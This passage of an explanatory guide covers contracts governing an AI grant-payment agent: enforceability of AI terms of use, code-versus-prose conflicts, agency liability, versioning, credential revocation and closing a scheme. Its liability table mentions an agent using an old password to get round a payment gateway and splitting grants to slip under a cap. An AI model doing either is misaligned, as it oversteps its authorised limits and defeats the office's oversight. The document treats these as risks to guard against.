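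There seems to be no public record yet of anyone using LCP live or deciding a dispute on its evidence. The file costs almost nothing to publish, but Four Pillars points out that nothing forces a seller to publish it and that it helps only in the rare case of a dispute. OpenAI, Stripe and Coinbase, which have the largest commerce protocols, aren't among the founders and could build the same function into those protocols. Four Pillars discloses that it may have investments in some of the projects it discusses, so its doubts are more persuasive than its praise.

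LCP leaves the procedure to the forum, while other drafts try to encode it. One, submitted to the IETF (2025), covers filings, evidence and awards in a form that both software and people can read, though such drafts have no official standing. Agent Legal Context's *Dispute Resolution*, an earlier relative of LCP, lists eleven states from "filed" to "enforced", including an appeal against the first ruling. It has no way back from "rejected", the state for filings that don't meet the requirements, so a clerk's mistake there would end the case.

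The same draft lets software alone resolve disputes below a threshold that the seller sets, such as 1,000 dollars. That may be reasonable for two companies arguing over a faulty file. If the grant office copied the clause for its applicants with a 1,000-dollar threshold, every dispute over a 500-euro grant would fall below it, and a person would see the appeal only if the software failed to resolve it.

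## Making the contract binding and changing it safely

The grant office's gateway can block a 620-euro payment by itself, but the office needs the law to make the provider refund a payment, delete a file or keep the system running for another two months. To be legally enforceable, a clause needs assent (the other side agreed to it), notice (the other side had a fair chance to read it first) and a remedy that a court can order.

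A signed contract supplies the first two. Drafters more often neglect the remedy. If the agent pays 620 euros instead of 500, the office may have lost 120 euros, which is less than a lawyer would charge to write a letter. The contract should set the consequence in advance, for example a credit for the excess on the provider's next invoice. The sum should bear some relation to the loss, because courts in many countries reduce or refuse to enforce excessive penalties.

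The applicants haven't signed the contract. Many legal systems let two parties give a third person a right she can enforce herself, but usually only if the contract shows that they meant to. The appeal clause should therefore state, in a separate sentence, that applicants can enforce their right to appeal.

### What posted terms of use are worth

The terms that AI companies post on their websites are weaker than a signed contract. Henderson and Lemley (2024) point out in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that companies had suspended some accounts for breaking such terms, but no model's creator had sued for damages or an injunction. Stable Diffusion was an obvious test case, because its licence forbids uses that harass people and many people have used the model to make intimate images of others without their consent. San Francisco's city attorney, rather than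 a model's creator, brought the lawsuit over such images that Henderson and Lemley cite.

They suspect that the companies have little to sue with. A copyright licence works because the owner could otherwise forbid copying, and the companies may not own a copyright in the things they license:

- **Outputs.** The US Copyright Office requires a human author. If anyone qualifies, it is probably the user who wrote the prompt or reworked the result.
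- **Weights.** A training process sets billions of numbers that no person chose. A company could reply that copyright protects compiled software, which is also unreadable to people. Henderson and Lemley answer that a compiler translates code that a person wrote, while nobody wrote the weights in any form.
- **Training data.** The companies mostly don't own the data, and "everything we could download" is hardly a creative selection.
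- **The program that runs the model.** Copyright probably does protect this, but users can switch to another program that reads the same weights.

Contract claims don't require ownership, but they do require an agreement. Here it matters a great deal whether the model runs on the company's servers or on the user's:

| | Hosted service | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright claim | Weak for outputs. The user never receives the weights. | Weak, if the weights have no human author |
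| Contract claim | Plausible if the user clicked "I agree" or could easily see a link to the terms | Plausible against someone who accepted the terms at the official download page. Weak against someone who got a copy elsewhere. |
| What the company can do without a court | Close the account | Nothing to the copies already out |

People regularly re-upload open models with the licence changed or missing, and whoever downloads such a copy hasn't agreed to the original terms. The terms also don't bind a rival that trains on a model's answers after a user posts them online, because the rival never agreed to them.

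Even a valid agreement may be unenforceable in the United States, because federal copyright law can override state contract law. Courts disagree about how far this override, called preemption, reaches. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit held that a contract binds only its parties and so doesn't create anything equivalent to copyright. The Second Circuit ruled the other way in 2022, in a case where the lyrics site Genius accused Google of breaching its terms by copying its transcriptions. Genius didn't own the lyrics, and the court found that it was trying to control copying by contract. A clause that is enforceable in Chicago could therefore be unenforceable in New York.

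In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), Judge William Alsup went further. X had sued a company that collected and sold public posts, and he held that X couldn't use its terms to build a private copyright system over posts that belonged to its users. Henderson and Lemley conclude that bans on training a competing model are the terms most likely to be unenforceable. They think some narrow responsible-use terms may be enforceable, and would prefer legislators to forbid harmful uses by statute.

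*ProCD* remains the best reply to them, since many courts still follow it. There still seems to be no judgment that enforces a responsible-use clause, or refuses to, against someone who downloaded a model. In December 2024 Microsoft sued people who had used stolen keys to make harmful images with its hosted AI service, but it relied largely on hacking and fraud statutes. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the D.C. Circuit confirmed that copyright requires a human author, which supports what Henderson and Lemley say about outputs, but the case didn't concern weights.

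The most useful part of *X Corp.* for the grant office is the exception Alsup made by saying he wasn't concerned with an "arm's length contract between two sophisticated parties". The office and its provider negotiated their terms, and the office's promise to pay also makes preemption less likely. Preemption is an American doctrine in any case, and the EU gives databases a protection that the United States doesn't. But if the provider built its agent on an open model, the office shouldn't rely on that model's licence to prevent misuse. Any restriction the office needs has to be in its own contract.

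### When the prose and the code disagree

Suppose the signed contract sets a cap of 500 euros, an engineer types 5,000 into the gateway, and the agent pays somebody 3,000. The payment broke the contract if the prose prevails over the code, but was authorised if the code prevails.

The best-known experiment in giving code precedence over written terms was The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on the Ethereum blockchain and raised about $150 million in 2016. According to its website, the code set the terms and no other document could add to them. But the code's withdrawal function sent an investor's money before reducing the investor's balance. In June, an attacker exploited this flaw with a program that requested another withdrawal each time money arrived, taking about 3.6 million ether, then worth more than $50 million.

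It was hard to call this a breach under The DAO's own terms, and someone claiming to be the attacker made that argument in an open letter. Most of Ethereum's users rejected it, and in July they adopted a new version of the software that moved the money to a contract from which investors could reclaim it. A minority kept running the old version, where the attacker kept the ether. The investors had agreed to be bound by the code, but when it produced a result they didn't want, people overruled it without an agreed procedure for doing so.

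*Quoine v B2C2* shows what a court does when programs trade and the written terms say little about mistakes. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore. In April 2017 a fault stopped its program from placing new orders, which left few offers to sell ether. B2C2's trading program used a fallback price of 10 bitcoins per ether when it had too little market data. The market price was about 0.04. The exchange's software then forced two customers who had traded on credit to buy ether, and the only offers left were B2C2's. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoins for 309 ether, roughly 250 times the ether's market value.

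Quoine reversed the trades the next day, although its terms described filled orders as irreversible. In February 2020 Singapore's Court of Appeal held by four to one that this broke the contract. The trades could have been undone for mistake if B2C2 had known of the mistake. Because B2C2 traded through a program, the majority asked what the programmer had known from when he wrote it until the trades took place. He had picked a price that protected his firm, and hadn't expected anyone to trade at it by mistake. Jonathan Mance, who dissented, would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and would have let Quoine reverse them.

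The majority's test makes the drafting history important. If the grant office's provider learned in March that the gateway miscounted and said nothing until June, its emails could decide the case. The test also means that a drafter who wants obvious errors reversed has to say so in the contract.

| Rule | Advantage | Weakness | The 3,000-euro payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose first | People who can't read code can rely on what they signed | The system may have acted on the wrong rule for months | A breach |
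| Code first | Everyone can find out in advance what will happen, if they can read code | Bugs become terms | Authorised |
| A named arbiter | Can deal with cases that nobody foresaw | Takes time, and the arbiter may be wrong or partial | Depends on the arbiter, who would probably call it an error |

Code first can suit two trading firms that both test the program and can afford a loss, but it doesn't suit the grant office, because an applicant can't be expected to inspect the gateway. Prose first handles the typing error but doesn't help when the prose is ambiguous. If the agent approves a grant on 31 March and the city pays it on 1 April, "60,000 euros a month" doesn't determine which month the grant counts toward. The code has to assign it to one of them, and that reading may be as reasonable as the other.

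A combination works better:

> The signed text prevails over the rules in the gateway. If the text allows more than one reading, the worked cases in Annex 2 determine its meaning. If they don't settle the point, the arbiter named in Annex 3 decides within five working days. Until then, the lower limit applies to payments, and the reading that favours the applicant applies to appeals. An applicant keeps money received in good faith, unless a statute requires repayment.

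Annex 2 can hold the test cases the office wrote when it checked the code, so the two sides will already have agreed on them. The arbiter only interprets the clause, and an applicant's appeal still goes to a reviewer.

### Rules on automated contracts

The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), which drafts texts for states to enact, adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. Under the model law, a contract isn't invalid merely because no person reviewed what the software did, and its terms may be in computer code. The parties can agree on who an automated action is attributed to. If they don't, it is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose.

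The model law also bars a party from relying on an automated action if the other party couldn't reasonably have expected it and the first party knew, or should have known, that the other didn't expect it. The "should have known" standard is closer to Mance's test than to the majority's in *Quoine*. But a model law binds nobody until a state enacts it, and this one leaves conflicts between prose and code to ordinary rules of interpretation.

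Article 36 of the EU's Data Act is binding, although its scope is narrow. Since September 2025 it has covered companies that supply smart contracts for carrying out data-sharing agreements. The software must:

- withstand errors and manipulation;
- control who has access;
- have a way to stop or interrupt it;
- allow an archive of its transactions, logic and code after it ends;
- be consistent with the agreement that it carries out.

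The last requirement in effect gives the written terms priority over the code. Article 36 does not cover the grant office's payments, but it could cover a program that automatically released records to a university under a data-sharing agreement.

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would delete Article 36. The part that amended the AI Act is already law and did not change Article 36. The part on data still has to be negotiated with the European Parliament, so Article 36 remains in force until those negotiations produce a text that repeals it. All five requirements are sensible for the grant office even if the article is repealed, and the contract can include them.

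### Who answers when the agent exceeds its authority

Agency law determines who pays when a person acting for someone else exceeds her authority. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives the example of a human agent who spends $150 when her authority covers only $100. She may owe the $50 difference herself. But her authority includes whatever she "reasonably understands" to be necessary for the task, even if it isn't in her written instructions, so she might be able to justify part of the excess.

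Neither half of this carries over well to software. An AI agent has no money to pay the difference, and the law generally doesn't treat it as a person who could owe money. Implied authority also fits poorly with caps. If an agent decides that an urgent case needs 620 euros, the provider shouldn't be able to argue that the agent reasonably understood this as part of its job. The contract should list the agent's powers and state that it has no others.

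That sentence settles the matter between the office and the provider, but outsiders may never have seen it. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) explains that contract disputes with third parties depend on what the third party knew about the agent's relationship with its principal, the person it acts for. This gives the office a legal reason to publish its caps. A translator who accepts an order for 90 euros will find it harder to demand payment if the office's public terms limit each order to 40 euros.

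The principal may have to pay for harm an agent causes even if the agent ignored the principal's instructions. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) distinguishes liability for the principal's own failure to supervise from vicarious liability, which arises from the principal's relationship with the agent. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) uses agency law only as an analogy and proposes a comparable rule for whoever designs, deploys or supervises an AI agent. It suggests a higher standard for agents built for one field, such as a grant agent, than for general-purpose agents used in that field.

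The cases so far suggest that companies can be held responsible for what their AI systems do. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites two from 2024. In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In *Mobley v Workday*, a US court let a claim proceed on the theory that a company selling software to screen job applicants had acted as the employers' agent. So a provider can't assume that only its customer will sue. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over alleged cyberattacks by its agents, and that case may show how far a provider has to go in safeguarding its models.

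Blycha and colleagues warn that current protocols can prove that an agent was technically authorised, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly gave it that authority. A contract can fill the gap between its own parties by assigning each kind of failure in advance:

| What went wrong | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|
| The office loaded a cap of 5,000 euros | The office |
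| The provider's update made the agent split large grants in two | The provider |
| The agent used an old password to get round the gateway | Whoever had the duty to cancel the password |
| An applicant forged a payslip that the agreed checks couldn't detect | The office, which may reclaim the money from the applicant |

In all four rows, an applicant entitled to a grant should be able to claim it from the office without having to find out whose software failed.

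### Changing the terms

The terms will need to change when prices rise, a law changes or the provider retires a model. In Song's method for enterprise agents, the contract gets a new version number first, then the test situations change, and then the software does. If engineers changed the software first, they could test it only against their own idea of what the change was for.

At the grant office, raising the cap from 500 to 600 euros would go like this:

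1. The head of the office and the provider approve version 2.0 of the contract, to take effect on 1 May.
2. The office replaces its test requests at 500.00 and 500.01 euros with requests at 600.00 and 600.01.
3. Engineers change the rule and run all the tests on a copy of the system.
4. At midnight on 1 May, the new text and the new rule take effect together.

The delay in the first step prevents a mismatch that Song's order could otherwise create. If version 2.0 applied from the day people signed it, the figure would be 600 in the prose but 500 in the gateway until the engineers had finished. If the engineers miss the date, the office should postpone both changes.

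Song's contract gets a new version only when the required behaviour changes, so correcting a typing error in the code does not create one. A retired rule keeps its identifier and its replacement gets a new one, so if the 500-euro cap was R03, a letter from March that cites R03 will never refer to the 600-euro cap that replaced it. A separate list, the release manifest, records the versions of everything that ran together, including the contract, the prompts, the model and the tool definitions. If a release goes wrong, the office restores every version on the previous list. Each run is linked to its manifest, so the office can answer an adviser who asks which model read an applicant's payslip.

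In Song's scheme, only the contract's owner may change it. Engineers can report that a rule is unworkable because the records lack a field, but they can't quietly relax the rule. Software that improves its own prompts also may not alter the criteria it is scored on. Song writes about agents inside one organisation, where a single owner makes sense. In a contract between two companies, both must sign any term that binds them both.

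Applicants do not sign the contract, so it should limit what the two signatories can do to them. A shorter appeal period, say 20 days instead of 30, should apply only to decisions made after the change. A change that favours applicants can also apply to pending applications.

Notice of a new term has to reach the people the term is meant to bind. A month before the disputed trades, Quoine posted a document on its website that allowed it to cancel trades at "aberrant" prices. It couldn't rely on that clause against B2C2, because posting alone hadn't made it part of their contract. The office should send the provider each new version of the contract and get a signature. Applicants can find the version that applied to them in their decision letters.

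| Change | New contract version? | Who approves | Notice | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher cap | Yes | Office and provider | Published 14 days before | All tests of payments |
| Shorter time to appeal | Yes | Office and provider, if the law allows it | Published 30 days before, for new decisions only | All tests of deadlines |
| A new tool for the agent | Yes, since the contract lists the permitted tasks | Office and provider | Published on the day | All |
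| The provider retires the model | No, but a new release | Office, after testing | 90 days from the provider | All |
| A typing error in a rule | No, but a new release | An engineer and a second reviewer | A note in the log, and letters to anyone affected | The rule and those that depend on it |

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that an agent's powers grow if a tool's operator changes the tool's description or adds a function, even if nobody has deployed new code. It recommends fresh approval whenever an agent gains a tool, a tool's format changes or the agent starts delegating to another agent. The gateway can enforce this by storing a hash of each tool's description and refusing calls to any tool whose hash has changed.

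Changing the model requires more testing than changing a number in the contract. Song treats a forced model change as a separate release that must be tested again even if no code has changed. In his example, average accuracy rises from 86 to 91 percent while the agent gets 4 percent worse at a compliance rule. Because an average can hide such a decline, he sets a separate threshold for each situation. He also repeats each test, because a model may answer the same request differently each time, and counts a case as passed only if every repetition succeeds.

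Repetition alone doesn't catch rare faults. Suppose the new model would wrongly propose a payment into a third person's account in 1 percent of cases:

```
One test case, 10 runs:       0.99^10  ≈ 90% chance that all pass
30 test cases, 10 runs each:  0.99^300 ≈  5% chance that all pass
```

With one case, the office would probably approve the faulty model, but with 30 it would probably catch the fault, provided the fault is about equally likely in each case and each run. If the fault appears only with handwritten letters and none of the 30 cases includes one, no number of runs will reveal it, so the gateway should stay in place after the tests. The office should also add every fault it finds in live use to the tests, and never remove a case just because the new model fails it.

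### Taking away the agent's powers

When a contract ends, the office has to cancel the agent's credentials everywhere. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a specification for agents' access to tools, requires the cancellation to take effect immediately at every point of access, including the one that lists the available tools. The system has to log every later attempt with a fixed reason code. These entries reveal when an agent is still running somewhere, for example if it keeps trying to pay grants the day after closing.

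Withdrawing authority is harder when agents have passed work to other agents. Suppose the grant agent and the city's school-meals agent share a translation agent. If the grant office withdraws its authority, translations for school meals should continue. *VERA* (2026) therefore withdraws a single link between two agents instead of a whole credential, and stops an agent only when no valid link leads back to someone entitled to authorise it. This has to work across organisations, and each service must be able to check the result from signed evidence it already holds.

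If both offices withdraw on the same day, the program must remove both links before checking whether the translation agent still has a valid one. Each withdrawal taken alone leaves the agent with one valid link, so a program that evaluated them separately and combined the results would not stop the agent.

### Closing with 40 cases open

An agent that spends its last euro on work has nothing left to pay for stopping. *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, the design in which an agent must prove that each call keeps to the contract, deals with this in an example about cloud computing. A company lets an agent rent computers within a budget B, and the contract has to close by a deadline d. The bill so far is b, the running jobs can add at most r an hour, and stopping them takes up to h hours. At time t, these must hold:

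```
b + r × h ≤ B      enough money left to stop
t + h ≤ d          enough time left to stop
```

The control program checks at intervals of p hours. It may wait for the next check only if both conditions would still hold by then:

```
b + r × (p + h) ≤ B
t + p + h ≤ d
```

With a budget of 1,000 euros, jobs that cost up to 20 euros an hour, two hours needed to stop them and a check every hour, the program may wait while the bill is at most 1,000 − 20 × (2 + 1) = 940 euros. At 941 euros it stops the jobs, which costs at most another 40, so the final bill is at most 981. The contract can continue because only the money ran short. If the time condition fails, the program stops the jobs and closes the contract.

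The reserve can't run out halfway through stopping. After one of the two hours, the bill may have risen by 20 euros, but the amount still needed for stopping has fallen by 20, so the sum of the two stays the same.

Now suppose the city closes the hardship scheme, with 40 cases open and none of them worth more than 500 euros. On the first day, a Monday, the office stops taking applications and cancels the agent's credentials. Officials have to finish by hand:

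| Open cases | Work for each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 24 undecided applications | 30 minutes | 12 hours |
| 10 pending appeals | 2 hours | 20 hours |
| 6 approved grants that the bank hasn't confirmed | 10 minutes | 1 hour |

If the officials can spare four hours a day between them, the 33 hours take nine working days. They should sort the cases by due date, since an appeal that arrived nine working days ago needs an answer tomorrow. But the office can't close when the work is done, because the last people it refuses can still appeal:

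| Step | Latest day |
|---|---|
| Officials decide the last application | 11 |
| The applicant receives the letter | 15 |
| Her 30 days to appeal end | 45 |
| The office's 10 working days to answer end | 59 |
| The bank pays her, if she wins | 61 |

So h is 61 days, and the work itself takes only the first 11. If the office reviews its position once a week, p is 7 days, and the office has to start closing at least 68 days before its contract with the provider ends. Otherwise officials could lose access to the case system while an applicant still has the right to an answer.

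The money needs the same treatment. The count of 40 leaves out people whom the office refused in the past month and who haven't appealed yet. If 30 of the month's 200 refused applicants usually appeal, and 10 already have, the office should expect about 20 more. Suppose the provider charges 50 euros a day to keep the case system available:

```
Grants in the 40 open cases:   40 × 500 = 20,000
Further appeals expected:      20 × 500 = 10,000
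Case system:                   61 × 50  =  3,050
Reserve, without salaries:                33,050
```

The first and third lines are upper limits, as the method requires, but the second is only a forecast. If all the other 190 people appealed and won, they would be owed up to 95,000 euros. The office can't sensibly lock up that much money for such an unlikely event, so the city should promise in writing to pay any successful appeals that the reserve can't cover. Those 20 appeals would also need about 40 hours of work, spread over the following weeks.

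Bills can arrive after the closing date too. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* therefore counts the full limit of each payment order when someone issues it, not when the receipt arrives. If nobody can issue new orders after closing and the payment company respects the limits, late charges still fit within the budget. The office should do the same for translations it has ordered but not yet paid for.

The office should keep each decision's log entry and release manifest until the deadline for going to court has passed, even after the system is shut down. It can't count on rerunning the model, since the provider may have retired it by then. The office should revoke the private keys that signed the logs but keep the public keys, which are needed to check the old signatures.

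The office should delete bank statements and doctors' letters once they can no longer be needed for an appeal or court case and no statute requires the office to keep them. The provider should confirm in writing that it has deleted its copies. Late appeals may arrive after the office has closed, so the contract should name the official who will decide whether to accept them.
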